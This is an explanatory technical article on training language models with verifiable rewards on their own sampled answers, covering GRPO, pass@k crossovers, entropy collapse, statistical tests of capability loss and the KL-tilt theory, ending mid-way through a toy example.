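# Distribution sharpening and entropy collapse when models train on self-generated samples

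## What happens when a model is trained on its own successful answers?

A large language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, draws one at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. Because of the random draw, the same model can produce a hundred different solutions to the same mathematics problem, some right and some wrong. To make use of this variety, developers let a model attempt many problems, check the attempts automatically, and train the model to produce more of the ones that passed. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, call large-scale training of this kind the key driver behind reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1.

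Training a model on its own successful answers usually raises the share of problems it solves on the first try. The effect on the rest of its output is less settled. Training may only shift probability toward outputs the model already favoured or correct answers it already produced occasionally, which researchers call sharpening. In many runs the model also becomes nearly certain of every next token, which is called entropy collapse. Repeated sampling then produces little that is new.

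Two terms from reinforcement learning recur throughout. The policy is the model viewed as a probability distribution over outputs for a given problem. The base model is the policy before the training stage under study, and we measure the gains and losses from training against it.

### One step of training

A verifier, which is a program or rule, checks whether each output is right or wrong. For a mathematics problem, it compares the final answer with the known one; for code, it runs unit tests. *Tulu 3* (2024), which documents an open recipe for training language models after their initial pretraining, introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). An older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, scores outputs with a second neural network called the reward model, which RLVR replaces with a verifier. In the *Tulu 3* runs, a correct output received a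 reward of 10 and any other output received 0.

How does a mark turn into a change in the model? RLVR runs typically use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Suppose the policy writes eight answers to one problem and the verifier passes two of them. The rewards are two ones and six zeros, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. GRPO gives each answer a score, its advantage:

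advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Each correct answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58, and every token in an answer receives that answer's advantage. The update then adjusts the model's parameters to make tokens with a positive advantage more probable in their context and tokens with a negative advantage less probable. The slightly changed model then answers new problems, and the cycle repeats.

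An answer's score therefore depends on how the other answers in its group do. If only one of eight attempts succeeds, it gets +2.65, but if seven succeed, each gets only +0.38. If all eight pass or all eight fail, no answer differs from the mean, so the problem contributes nothing to that step. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives this dependence as the reason developers often run GRPO with many samples per prompt. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 for each question. Eight is also common, and *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used that number in its experiments. With eight samples, a problem that the policy solves one time in twenty yields no successes in about two groups out of three.

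GRPO in its original form restrains changes to the policy in two ways. Clipping removes the incentive to push a token's probability beyond a set ratio of its old value within one batch of samples. A KL penalty discourages the policy from moving away from a reference policy, usually an earlier copy of itself. The KL penalty is optional, and Yue and colleagues left it out of their main comparison of algorithms.

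Rejection-sampling fine-tuning is a simpler way to reach a similar goal. The developer samples many answers, discards those that fail a filter, and trains the model to imitate the rest, as it would imitate human-written solutions. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, sampled 100 solutions to each training question in GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. They dropped every solution with a wrong answer or a faulty calculation, kept one solution for each distinct list of equations, and added these to the original training data. One round raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model from 35.9% to 41.7%.

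GRPO directly lowers the probability of wrong answers. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning discards them, so they lose probability only because the imitated answers gain it. A single round of rejection sampling also draws all its samples from the starting model, whereas GRPO keeps sampling from the policy as it changes. *DeepSeekMath* also tested a hybrid that imitates correct answers sampled from the changing policy. The hybrid clearly beat the one-round version late in training, and GRPO beat the hybrid.

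### Counting attempts

The obvious measure of success is pass@1, the probability that a single sample solves a problem, averaged over the problems in a test set. Pass@k generalises this to the probability that at least one of k independent samples solves the problem, which is 1 − (1 − p)^k for a problem with success rate p.

A model's success rate on a single attempt can be very different from its chance of succeeding at least once in many attempts. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) shows three programming problems that the model Codex solved with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. A single attempt at the hardest problem almost always fails, but at least one of a hundred attempts succeeds about 39% of the time.

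Drawing exactly k samples and noting whether any passed gives a noisy estimate of pass@k. Chen and colleagues draw a larger number n instead (200 in their experiments), count the c samples that pass, and work out how often k samples picked from that pool would include at least one success:

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Suppose 2 of 10 samples pass and k is 3. Of the 120 ways to choose three samples, 56 include only failures, so the estimate is 1 − 56/120, or about 0.53. Chen and colleagues show that using the observed pass rate as p in 1 − (1 − p)^k gives a biased estimate that is too low on average. In this example, p is 0.2 and the result is 0.49.

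Coverage is the share of problems that a model solves at least once within a stated large number of samples. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) found that coverage keeps rising over a wide range of sample counts. Gemma-2B, a small model from Google, solved 0.02% of a set of competitive programming problems with one sample each and 7.1% with 10,000. The number of samples has to be stated because, as Brown and colleagues point out, any model that gives every sequence a nonzero probability would solve every problem with enough samples.

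A solution that turns up once in thousands of attempts is useful if a reliable verifier can pick it out. Without one, it loses most of its value. On MATH, a benchmark of harder word problems, Brown and colleagues raised the coverage of a Llama 3 model from 82.9% to 98.44% by going from 100 samples to 10,000. When they chose one final answer by majority vote or with a reward model, accuracy rose at best from 40.50% to 41.41%.

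Comparisons at large k need care. The best temperature, a sampling setting that controls how evenly probability is spread across possible next tokens, depends on k. For one Codex model, Chen and colleagues found that 0.2 worked best at k = 1 and 0.8 at k = 100. Lucky guesses can also inflate the results. If the answer to a problem is a whole number from 0 to 999, a random guess is correct once in a thousand tries on average, and a verifier that checks only the final number accepts it. Yue and colleagues therefore manually checked the reasoning behind correct answers to some of the hardest problems.

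### Variety of what?

Pass@k measures the chance of success, which is related to the variety of a model's outputs but is not the same thing. Researchers often measure variety by token entropy. At a given point s in a text (the problem plus everything written so far), the entropy of the next-token distribution is

H(s) = −Σ p(a | s) log p(a | s)

where the sum runs over every token a in the vocabulary. Averaging H(s) over all positions in the sampled answers, and over problems, gives the model's token entropy. With natural logarithms, an even choice between two tokens scores 0.69 and a 99-to-1 choice scores 0.06. The Qwen2.5-Math-7B model that Xu and colleagues trained began at about 0.25, roughly the value for a 93-to-7 choice.

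Token entropy takes little compute to measure, and its fall during training is easy to track. But it describes uncertainty about the next token, so it doesn't show whether a model still has several ways to solve a problem. *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* (2026) reports several measures for one untrained base model, Qwen3-1.7B, on the 30 problems of AIME24, a mathematics competition for school students. Token entropy was 0.237, and the model gave an average of 8.94 distinct final answers per problem. When a classifier grouped solutions that used the same approach, there was about one group for every ten solutions.

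These numbers can change independently. Each of those competition problems has one right answer, so at least 7.94 of the 8.94 distinct answers were wrong, and training is meant to remove them. The model can therefore give less varied final answers without losing anything useful.

The variety of strategies, meaning distinct ways of solving a problem, is what most people have in mind when they worry about lost alternatives, and it is the hardest to count. Yuan and colleagues approximated it by counting distinct lists of equations. Their 7-billion-parameter model produced 53.3 correct solutions per question out of 100, but only 5.25 distinct lists. The 33-billion-parameter model produced 88.7 correct solutions but just 2.78 distinct lists, and fine-tuning on its solutions brought no improvement. Even these counts overstate the variety, because the procedure treated 3+4=7 and 4+3=7 as different.

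*Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) makes the distinction exact by splitting the entropy of a model's valid solutions into two parts:

entropy of valid solutions = entropy of strategies + entropy of wording within a strategy

If a model uses two strategies equally often and words each in two equally likely ways, it has four equally likely solutions. Their entropy is log 4, half from the choice of strategy and half from the wording. If training then eliminates one strategy while the other comes to have four equally likely wordings, the total entropy is still log 4, so measuring only the total would miss the loss of a strategy.

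In published experiments, token entropy does not always track the diversity of a model's outputs. In a question-answering test in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026), the model trained with GRPO had the lowest token entropy of those compared, yet the highest functional diversity and the highest pass@16. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a run in which token entropy collapsed while entropy measured over the meaning of the reasoning stayed high. The paper explains that most tokens carry out routine steps and become more certain as the model improves, which lowers the average. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that a model can also stay uncertain from token to token while its final solutions shrink to a narrow set.

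Measuring the entropy of whole answers instead of single tokens does not solve the problem. There are far more ways to be wrong than to be right, so high entropy may reflect mostly invalid reasoning, as *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) argues. A report of falling entropy is best treated as a reason to examine the solutions.

### Two problems, before and after

Training can make a model more likely to answer correctly on its first attempt but less likely to find a correct answer in many attempts. In an invented test with two problems, training raises the model's success rate on problem A from 0.5 to 0.9 and lowers it on problem B from 0.05 to 0.001. The chance of solving a problem at least once in k independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the success rate per attempt.

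| Samples (k) | Base, A | Base, B | Base, average | Trained, A | Trained, B | Trained, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.050 | 0.275 | 0.900 | 0.001 | 0.451 |
| 2 | 0.750 | 0.098 | 0.424 | 0.990 | 0.002 | 0.496 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 0.143 | 0.509 | 0.999 | 0.003 | 0.501 |
| 8 | 0.996 | 0.337 | 0.666 | 1.000 | 0.008 | 0.504 |
| 64 | 1.000 | 0.962 | 0.981 | 1.000 | 0.062 | 0.531 |

Training raises average pass@1 from 0.275 to 0.45. The damage to B barely affects this average because B contributed only 0.025 to it before training. From three samples onward, the base model scores higher. It solves A often enough that a few retries make up for its lower first-try accuracy, but retries don't make up for the trained model's lower accuracy on B in the same way. At 64 samples, the base model scores about 0.98 and the trained model about 0.53. This kind of reversal, where the trained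 model is ahead at small k and behind at larger k, is called a crossover.

The trained model can still solve problem B, but it would need about 3,300 samples to reach the 96% chance that the base model has with 64. In an ordinary evaluation, rare correct answers are hard to distinguish from absent ones, because an experimenter who draws 200 samples from the trained model will find no correct answer to B about 82% of the time.

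The success rates in the table are made up, and the arithmetic doesn't show that real training lowers the success rate on any real problem as it does on B. *DeepSeekMath* gave an early hint of such losses when it reported that its training improved the accuracy of majority votes but not pass@k. Yue and colleagues have since reported crossovers in mathematics, code and visual reasoning. Are these losses real, and do they hold across models, tasks and ways of training?

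Developers can also train a deployed model, or its successor, on the deployed model's own selected outputs. They collect traces, which are full records of the model's reasoning, actions and results on particular tasks, and keep those selected by users, tools or their own filters. This selection is often much less exact than selection by a verifier. Do models trained this way lose alternative solutions in the same way?

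## Does the trained model really solve fewer problems when given many attempts?

Most of the debate about crossovers goes back to experiments by Yue and colleagues. They compared published RLVR models with the base models they were trained from, drawing up to 1,024 answers to each problem from both. The trained models did better with one attempt (k = 1), but the base models caught up and passed them as k grew into the tens or hundreds. Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR narrows the range of problems a model can solve.

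### Crossovers in mathematics, code and images

In their mathematics experiments, Yue and colleagues compared base models with versions trained by SimpleRL-Zoo, an open project that applied GRPO to the training problems of GSM8K and MATH and rewarded only a correct final answer. The base models were Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. The benchmarks ranged from grade-school word problems to AIME24. Both models in a pair got the same prompt without worked examples, a temperature of 0.6 and a limit of 16,384 tokens per answer.

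On Minerva, a benchmark with many physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained counterpart by about 9 percentage points at k = 128. Two other trained models, Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B (DAPO is a variant of GRPO), were known for strong results on AIME24. On that benchmark, they led their base models by as much as 30 points at low k but fell behind as k increased.

Yue and colleagues found much the same pattern in code and visual mathematics, where the trained models again led at small k and trailed at large k. For code, they tested a 7-billion-parameter model trained on about 12,000 programming problems, and the stronger DeepCoder-14B. For visual mathematics, they trained an image-capable Qwen model on geometry problems and tested it on visual mathematics questions, excluding multiple-choice ones.

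Training removed more problems from the list of solved problems than it added. The 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME24 problems at least once, and the trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a stretch of 51 programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the starting model had not solved.

A separate experiment followed a single GRPO run on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems, and tested the model on 821 problems it had not trained on.

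| Training steps | pass@1 (%) | pass@256 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Most of the gain in pass@1 came in the first 150 steps, during which pass@256 fell by less than one point. The next 300 steps raised pass@1 by only three points and lowered pass@256 by more than four. By the end, the trained model's pass@256 was 5.2 points below the base model's, a difference of about 43 problems.

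Other results from the same experiment fit poorly with a general claim of narrowing. Yue and colleagues also trained the model with five other reinforcement learning algorithms, and the models trained with three of them (PPO, RLOO and Reinforce++) exceeded the base model's pass@256 on the held-out problems. In the main comparison on MATH500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, the models trained with all six algorithms exceeded it. These gains are small, but some of the drops below the base model are also small.

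Too little randomness in sampling does not fully explain why the trained model does worse at large k. Yue and colleagues raised its temperature until its token entropy matched the base model's. This helped slightly, but the trained model still solved fewer problems than the base model.

### Were the solutions already there?

Yue and colleagues also claim that the trained model's reasoning already exists in the base model's output distribution. Their evidence is perplexity, which measures how predictable a text of T tokens is to a model:

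perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σ log p(token | problem and earlier tokens))

Perplexity is low when a model gives a text's tokens high probability on average. The trained model's answers had low perplexity under the base model, similar to that of the answers the base model was most likely to write.

This is weak evidence for such a broad claim, because the analysis covers only two AIME24 problems, with 16 answers to each from each model. Perplexity is also an average over tokens, so it can stay low even when an answer depends on a single step that the base model would almost never take. If one token in a 1,000-token answer has a probability of one in a million, it raises the perplexity of the whole answer by only about 1.4%. The lists of solved problems are better evidence, since they record what the base model actually produced.

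Distillation, in which a model learns to imitate a stronger model's written solutions, gave a different result. Yue and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions, and the distilled model scored well above the base model at every k they tested. Further training therefore does not have to reduce coverage, at least when the solutions come from a better model.

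### The lucky-guess objection

A base model could also score higher than the trained model at large k without being able to solve more problems. If each blind guess at an AIME answer has a one in a thousand chance of being right, 1,024 guesses would include the right answer about 64% of the time. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) similarly argue in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that base models often write faulty or incomplete reasoning that happens to end in the right number, and that pass@k counts this as a success.

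Their alternative, CoT-Pass@K, counts a sample only if both the final answer and the chain of thought (the written reasoning before it) are correct. The estimator is otherwise the same as for pass@k. Suppose 4 of 128 samples reach the right answer but only one of those 4 has a correct chain of thought. Then pass@64 is 0.94 and CoT-Pass@64 is 0.50.

There were too many solutions to check by hand, so Wen and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter language model to grade each one several times. They report results with a solution counted as correct if any, all or a majority of its grades were approvals. They compared DAPO-32B with its base model, a pair that Yue and colleagues had also tested. The base model caught up under ordinary pass@k, as before, but the trained model stayed ahead under CoT-Pass@K on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 up to K = 1,024. The gap was wider on the 2025 problems, which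 appeared too late to be in the base model's training data.

Wen and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect better reasoning. GRPO rewards only final answers, but if sound reasoning leads to correct answers more often than faulty reasoning does, it gets the higher average advantage. Suppose 20% of a model's solutions use sound reasoning, and 90% of those reach the correct answer, compared with 10% of the rest. The average reward is then 0.26, with a standard deviation of 0.44. Sound solutions get an average advantage of +1.46 and faulty ones −0.36, so the update favours sound reasoning. The argument assumes a group large enough for a stable average, and it applies only to the training problems. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that it can also fail where a bias in the base model leads to the right answer for the wrong reason.

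It is unclear how much of the crossover this explains. Measured by CoT-Pass@K, the trained model had much less of an advantage on MATH500 and AMC23, another competition set, and none on Minerva. Wen and colleagues suggest the Minerva result arose because DAPO-32B trained on problems with whole-number answers, while Minerva has many physics questions with free-form ones. But Yue and colleagues found their 9-point gap on Minerva, though with a different trained model.

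Yue and colleagues anticipated the objection that correct answers might be lucky guesses. Their strongest evidence is that the crossovers also appeared in code, where a program that passes every unit test is very unlikely to be a lucky guess. The curves also still crossed on AIME24 after they removed problems that looked guessable. They then read the successful solutions to problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On the filtered AIME24 set, the base model had sound solutions for 5 of 6 and the trained model for 4 of 6.

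These manual checks are small, and none repeats Wen and colleagues' comparison at K = 1,024. Wen and colleagues, however, tested few trained models, only in mathematics, and relied on a fallible judge. They also require reasoning to be complete as well as accurate, so a terse solution that skips steps can count as a failure. Yue and colleagues set aside one AIME24 solution as ambiguous for that reason. Lucky answers probably account for part of the base model's lead on AIME at many attempts, but they are a poor explanation for the results in code.

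### Telling a crossover from noise

Both sides of this dispute accept that the pass@k curves cross. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why* (Yang, 2026) tests whether the crossings are statistically reliable.

The quantity to test is the trained model's pass@k minus the base model's on the same problems. This difference turns from positive to negative at a crossover. With 128 samples per problem, the estimates of pass@64 and pass@65 come from the same 128 answers, so an unlucky draw shifts both, as well as the estimates at nearby values of k. A long stretch where the difference is below zero may therefore come from one unlucky draw.

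Separate error bars at each k don't solve this. A 95% interval at one chosen k may miss the true value 5% of the time, but the chance that at least one of 128 intervals misses is higher. The standard correction, dividing the permitted error rate by the number of tests, is too strict here because the estimates at different k are closely correlated. In one simulation, Yang found that this correction cut the chance of detecting a real loss from about 22% to 11%.

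Yang instead builds a simultaneous confidence band, which is meant to contain the entire true curve 95% of the time. The procedure works as follows:

1. Compute each problem's own difference curve and subtract the average curve from it.
2. Draw one random weight per problem from a normal distribution and multiply that problem's whole curve by it.
3. Combine the weighted curves into one simulated error curve, and repeat with new weights 4,000 times.
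4. Make the band just wide enough, in standard errors, to contain 95% of the simulated curves along their full length.

The simulation multiplies each problem's whole curve by a single weight, which preserves the correlation between neighbouring values of k. Yang counts a crossover as supported only if the band lies entirely above zero at some k and entirely below zero at a larger one. The band also gives a range for the first loss, the smallest k at which the trained model is truly behind. A weaker, one-sided test checks only whether the trained model is behind at any k.

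### Answers that run out of room

Besides statistical noise, the limit on answer length is also a problem. Every evaluation sets one, and an answer cut off before its final line counts as wrong. Yang compared DeepScaleR-1.5B (1.5 billion parameters) with the distilled model that its RLVR training had started from, using the same 1,000 problems at each length limit.

| Token limit | Base answers cut off | Trained answers cut off | Trained model's lead at k = 1 (points) | Difference at largest k (points) | Crossover |
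|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8k | 30.6% | 12.2% | +19.1 | +0.5 (k = 64) | none |
| 16k | 15.5% | 1.9% | +8.3 | −1.1 (k = 256) | visible, not supported |
| 32k | 5.6% | 0.4% | +7.6 | −1.5 (k = 64) | supported |

More than half of the trained model's lead at the 8k-token limit disappeared when both models had enough tokens to finish their answers. The short limit also hid the trained model's disadvantage at large k, because unfinished base-model answers counted as wrong even if they might have turned out correct.

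A length limit can also make trained models look worse than they are. On programming problems with an 8k limit, DeepScaleR and another trained model, ProRL-1.5B, improved on their base model at k = 1 and showed no supported crossover. With a 2k limit, both scored significantly below the base model at every k up to 64, because the limit cut off 61% to 82% of their answers, compared with 50% of the base model's.

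Yang applied the band to nine public RLVR checkpoints at limits between 3k and 16k tokens. Four were SimpleRL-Zoo models that Yue and colleagues had used, and all four curves visibly crossed, between k = 25 and k = 74. Only one of the nine checkpoints, the 7-billion-parameter SimpleRL-Zoo model, met the criterion. Its band dropped below zero only from k = 114, and by less than a tenth of a percentage point. After correction for testing several models, none of the nine met the criterion.

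The evidence for losses is much weaker than the published curves suggest, but this doesn't show that the losses are absent. With 1,000 problems and 256 samples each, Yang estimates that the one-sided test would detect a loss as small as ProRL's only about 21% of the time. Reaching 80% would take 8,000 problems. Adding problems helps more than adding samples per problem, because the main uncertainty is which problems happen to be in the test set. For DeepScaleR at 16k tokens and a stricter significance level, 4,000 problems with 128 samples each give an 88% chance of detection, compared with 49% for 1,000 problems with 512 samples each. Yang did not rerun Minerva, so the 9-point gap there has not been tested this way.

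### Two models that cross and two that don't

For a cleaner test, Yang assembled 1,060 competition problems, removed any overlap with DeepScaleR's training set, and decided on the analysis before sampling. Each model generated 128 answers per problem with a limit of 32k tokens.

Two models with 1.5 billion parameters showed statistically supported crossovers, leading the base model at k = 1 but trailing it at k = 128. DeepScaleR went from 7.6 points ahead to 2.0 behind, first falling behind somewhere between k = 11 and k = 61. ProRL went from 11.4 points ahead to 2.1 behind, first falling behind between k = 12 and k = 63. Both results hold after correction for multiple tests. The length limit still cut off 7.8% of the base model's answers, against less than 1% of the trained models', but letting more of the base model's answers finish could only have increased its lead at high k.

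Two 7-billion-parameter models showed no evidence of solving fewer problems than their base models when given many attempts. AceReason-Nemotron-7B stayed ahead of its base model at every k up to 128, though its lead shrank from 5.3 points to 0.8. Skywork-OR1-7B started 3.7 points ahead and finished level. The difference can't safely be attributed to size, because these models also had different training data and methods. The three larger SimpleRL-Zoo models in the Qwen family, at 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, were all estimated to solve fewer problems than their base models at k = 128.

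Most of these answers are free-form numbers or expressions and none are multiple choice, so blind guessing should contribute very little. Wen and colleagues' more specific concern still applies because Yang's verifier checks final answers and does not grade the reasoning behind every base-model success.

### Training one model in different ways

Public models differ in too many respects to show which part of their training causes a loss, so Yang trained one base model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, in five ways. Four runs used GRPO for 100 updates on 8,000 problems, with 4, 8 or 16 samples per problem. One of these four had a KL penalty a tenth as strong as in the others. The fifth run fine-tuned the model on the reference solutions available for 1,405 of the same problems.

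Yang then tested all six models on 3,000 new problems, with each model writing 256 answers to every problem. On the 700 hardest problems, where at least one model had succeeded 8 times or fewer, each model wrote another 4,096 answers to each problem. The remaining problems could contribute almost nothing to the difference between models at such large k.

| Training | First k behind (estimate) | One-sided test for any loss, p | Difference at k = 4,096 (points) | 95% band at k = 4,096 |
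|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, 4 samples | 214 | 0.043 | −0.33 | −0.97 to +0.30 |
| GRPO, 8 samples | 178 | 0.008 | −0.57 | −1.22 to +0.09 |
| GRPO, 16 samples | 234 | 0.045 | −0.53 | −1.21 to +0.14 |
| GRPO, 4 samples, weak KL penalty | 216 | 0.075 | −0.47 | −1.10 to +0.17 |
| Reference solutions | never | 1.00 | +0.80 | +0.23 to +1.37 |

In the point estimates, all four GRPO models fell behind near k = 200 and were still behind at k = 4,096. The band supports a crossover only for the run with 8 samples, which first falls behind between k = 95 and k = 791. The runs with 4 and 16 samples pass the one-sided test at the 5% level, but the weak-KL run does not. Only the 8-sample run would still pass if the correction that Yang uses for the public models were applied to these four runs.

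At k = 4,096, the bands of all four GRPO models include zero, and the estimated deficits are small, between 10 and 17 problems out of 3,000. By comparison, the 8-sample run gained about 23 points at k = 1. The result is best read as one well-supported loss and three similar estimates that are less certain on their own.

The model that trained on reference solutions stayed significantly ahead of the base model at every k, and led by 24 problems at the end. Its gain at k = 1 was smaller, about 12 points. Like a distilled model, it learned from solutions it had not written. The comparison therefore does not separate the effect of imitation from that of reinforcement, or show what happens when a model imitates its own filtered answers. All of the runs were also short. DeepScaleR and ProRL trained for 17 to 30 times as many steps.

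### The problems that training loses

A falling curve could mean that training makes every hard problem a little harder. Yang's problem-by-problem counts point to something else.

When k equals the number of samples drawn, the difference between the models' pass@k scores depends only on two groups of problems. Locked problems are those the base model solved at least once in those samples and the trained model never solved. Newly solved problems are the reverse.

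difference = (newly solved problems − locked problems) / all problems

On the 1,060 competition problems, DeepScaleR has 33 locked problems and 12 newly solved ones, and the difference of 21 accounts for its deficit of 2.0 points. ProRL has 33 locked problems and 11 newly solved ones. Locked problems make up about 3% of the test for these two models, and about 2% for the two controlled GRPO runs, with 4 and 16 samples, that Yang breaks down in this way.

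Without the locked problems, both competition-test deficits become leads of about one point. This reversal is guaranteed at k = 128 because the calculation removes every loss and keeps every gain. A more useful control removed the 33 hardest problems the base model had solved, chosen without looking at the trained model's results, and both curves still crossed.

The hard problems that the trained models still solved mostly became easier. The base model solved 27 of the competition problems exactly once in 128 attempts. DeepScaleR failed to solve 16 of them and ProRL failed to solve 12, but on the rest the median success rate rose to seven times the base model's. Some of these failures may be chance. If training left a problem's success rate at 1 in 128, another 128 attempts would still miss it about 37% of the time. Chance doesn't explain the improvements, because at an unchanged rate the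 problems solved again would typically show one success, not seven.

The split is visible in two AIME 2024 problems, each of which the base model solved in 14 of 128 attempts. After ProRL's training, the model solved one in 105 of 128 attempts and the other in none. If the success rate on the second problem had stayed at 14 in 128, a run of 128 failures would occur less than once in a million tries. When Yang divided the trained model's answers to the first problem into two halves, 53 of 64 were correct in one half and 52 of 64 in the other.

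The base model's success rate on a problem does not determine how training will change that rate. In all 20 datasets examined, Yang rejected the hypothesis that a single curve maps old success rates to new ones. Once the analysis allows for this variation, hard problems improve on average. But pass@k at large k can fall even when the average success rate rises. For example, two problems with success rates of 1% each have an average pass@128 of 0.72. If one rises to 2% and the other falls to zero, the average success rate is unchanged, but average pass@128 drops to 0.46.

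On locked problems, over 99% of the trained model's answers ended normally with a final result in the required format, and Yang found no correct results that the verifier had missed. The most common wrong answer to each problem made up 51% to 58% of the attempts in the 32k-token tests, compared with 32% for unlocked problems of similar difficulty. In an earlier test of ProRL at 16k tokens, the share was 88%. In about half the cases, the trained model's most common wrong answer was also the base model's.

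On one olympiad problem, for example, the trained model gave 89/125 in 125 of 128 attempts. The right answer, 179/250, requires correcting for overlapping corner regions. In some attempts, the model identified the overlap in its written reasoning, then questioned it and returned to 89/125. Even when Yang supplied the opening of a correct base-model solution to such problems, the trained model usually still answered incorrectly.

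In the controlled runs, answers became much more concentrated after only 100 updates. The base model gave an average of 18.2 distinct final answers per problem in 256 attempts. GRPO reduced this to between 4.0 and 4.4 and raised the most common answer's share from 51% to at least 83%. Fine-tuning on reference solutions reduced the number of distinct answers to 8.6 and raised the share to 69%. Much of this concentration is on correct answers, but on a locked problem it is on a wrong one.

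## Why does rewarding success concentrate probability, and when must that cost something?

A verifier gives every correct answer the same reward, and in the simplest mathematical account of RLVR, training on that reward does not make a model drop some of its correct answers or stop solving certain problems. These losses appear when the account includes two limits of real models, which cannot represent every distribution over answers and must use a single set of parameters for every problem.

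### The ideal result of training with a KL penalty

Take a single problem, and let base(y) be the probability that the base model gives to output y. Training with a KL penalty searches for the policy q that maximises

average reward under q − λ × KL(q ‖ base)

The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(q ‖ base) = Σ q(y) log(q(y) / base(y)). It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as q moves away from the base model, and λ sets how much that movement costs. If q can be any distribution at all, the best one is

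q\*(y) = base(y) × exp(reward(y) / λ) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is the exponential tilt of the base model. Each output keeps its base probability, multiplied by a factor that depends only on its reward.

The proof is short. Dividing the objective by λ and collecting everything under one logarithm gives

Σ q(y) log( base(y) × exp(reward(y) / λ) / q(y) ) = log Z − KL(q ‖ q\*)

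Log Z is the same for every q. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two distributions are equal, so q\* uniquely maximizes the objective. The formula is much older than language models. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) connects it to the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution of statistical physics. With many problems, the objective splits into one such calculation per problem, as the proof in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) shows, so the ideal policy tilts the answers to each problem separately.

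When correct answers earn a reward of 1 and wrong answers earn 0, the tilt multiplies the probability of every correct answer by the same factor, exp(1/λ), before normalization. Suppose the base model gives two correct answers with probabilities 0.6 and 0.2, and a wrong one with probability 0.2.

| Penalty strength λ | Correct answer 1 | Correct answer 2 | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.600 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
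| 1 | 0.687 | 0.229 | 0.084 |
| 0.5 | 0.725 | 0.242 | 0.033 |
| 0.2 | 0.749 | 0.250 | 0.002 |
| Approaching 0 | 0.750 | 0.250 | 0 |

Weakening the penalty removes the wrong answer but leaves the two correct ones in a three-to-one ratio. The distribution becomes more concentrated, with the entropy of the answers falling from 0.95 to 0.56, but only because the wrong answer loses its probability.

Under the same formula, the tilt multiplies the odds of success (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) by exp(1/λ). At λ = 0.2 that factor is about 148, so a problem the base model solves once in 200 attempts would be solved 43% of the time after the tilt. Every problem the base model can solve would become easier, so pass@k would rise at every k. This explains the gain in first-try accuracy, but it predicts no crossovers. It also can't explain the AIME problem that one model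 solved in 14 of 128 attempts before training and in none afterwards.

### Many policies with a perfect score

Without the KL penalty, the reward does not determine a unique best policy. In the three-answer example, a policy scores exactly 1 whether it always gives the first correct answer, always gives the second, or mixes the two. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) treats this tie as a basic defect of right-or-wrong rewards, because infinitely many policies are optimal and the reward does not distinguish a policy that gives one correct answer from a policy that gives hundreds. This matters in practice because some developers leave out the KL penalty.

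A KL penalty breaks the tie between policies that are always right by favoring the one closest to the base model. That policy deletes the wrong answers and scales up the rest, and Dymetman calls it the filtered model. In the example, it is the row with 0.75, 0.25 and 0, and the tilt approaches it as λ goes to zero.

But a small λ also makes variety cheap to give up. When training moves from one policy to another, the objective changes by

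gain in success rate − λ × increase in KL from the base model

so if λ is tiny, a slight gain in success rate outweighs almost any loss of variety. Dymetman compares two policies on a problem with three correct and two wrong outputs. One policy is right 93% of the time and keeps the correct answers in the base model's proportions. The other is right 98% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on a single answer. Working through the numbers, the concentrated policy has the higher objective once λ drops below about 0.064.

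The filtered model would beat both, since it is always right and stays as close to the base model as an always-right policy can. But a language model may be unable to represent the filtered model, because it has to express its distribution one token at a time with a fixed architecture. Dymetman demonstrates the consequence with a toy policy that writes three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2. The verifier accepts the nine of 27 possible sequences whose first and last tokens match. The policy's last token depends only on the middle one, so the policy cannot copy the first token directly, but it can still be right every time by writing the same token three times.

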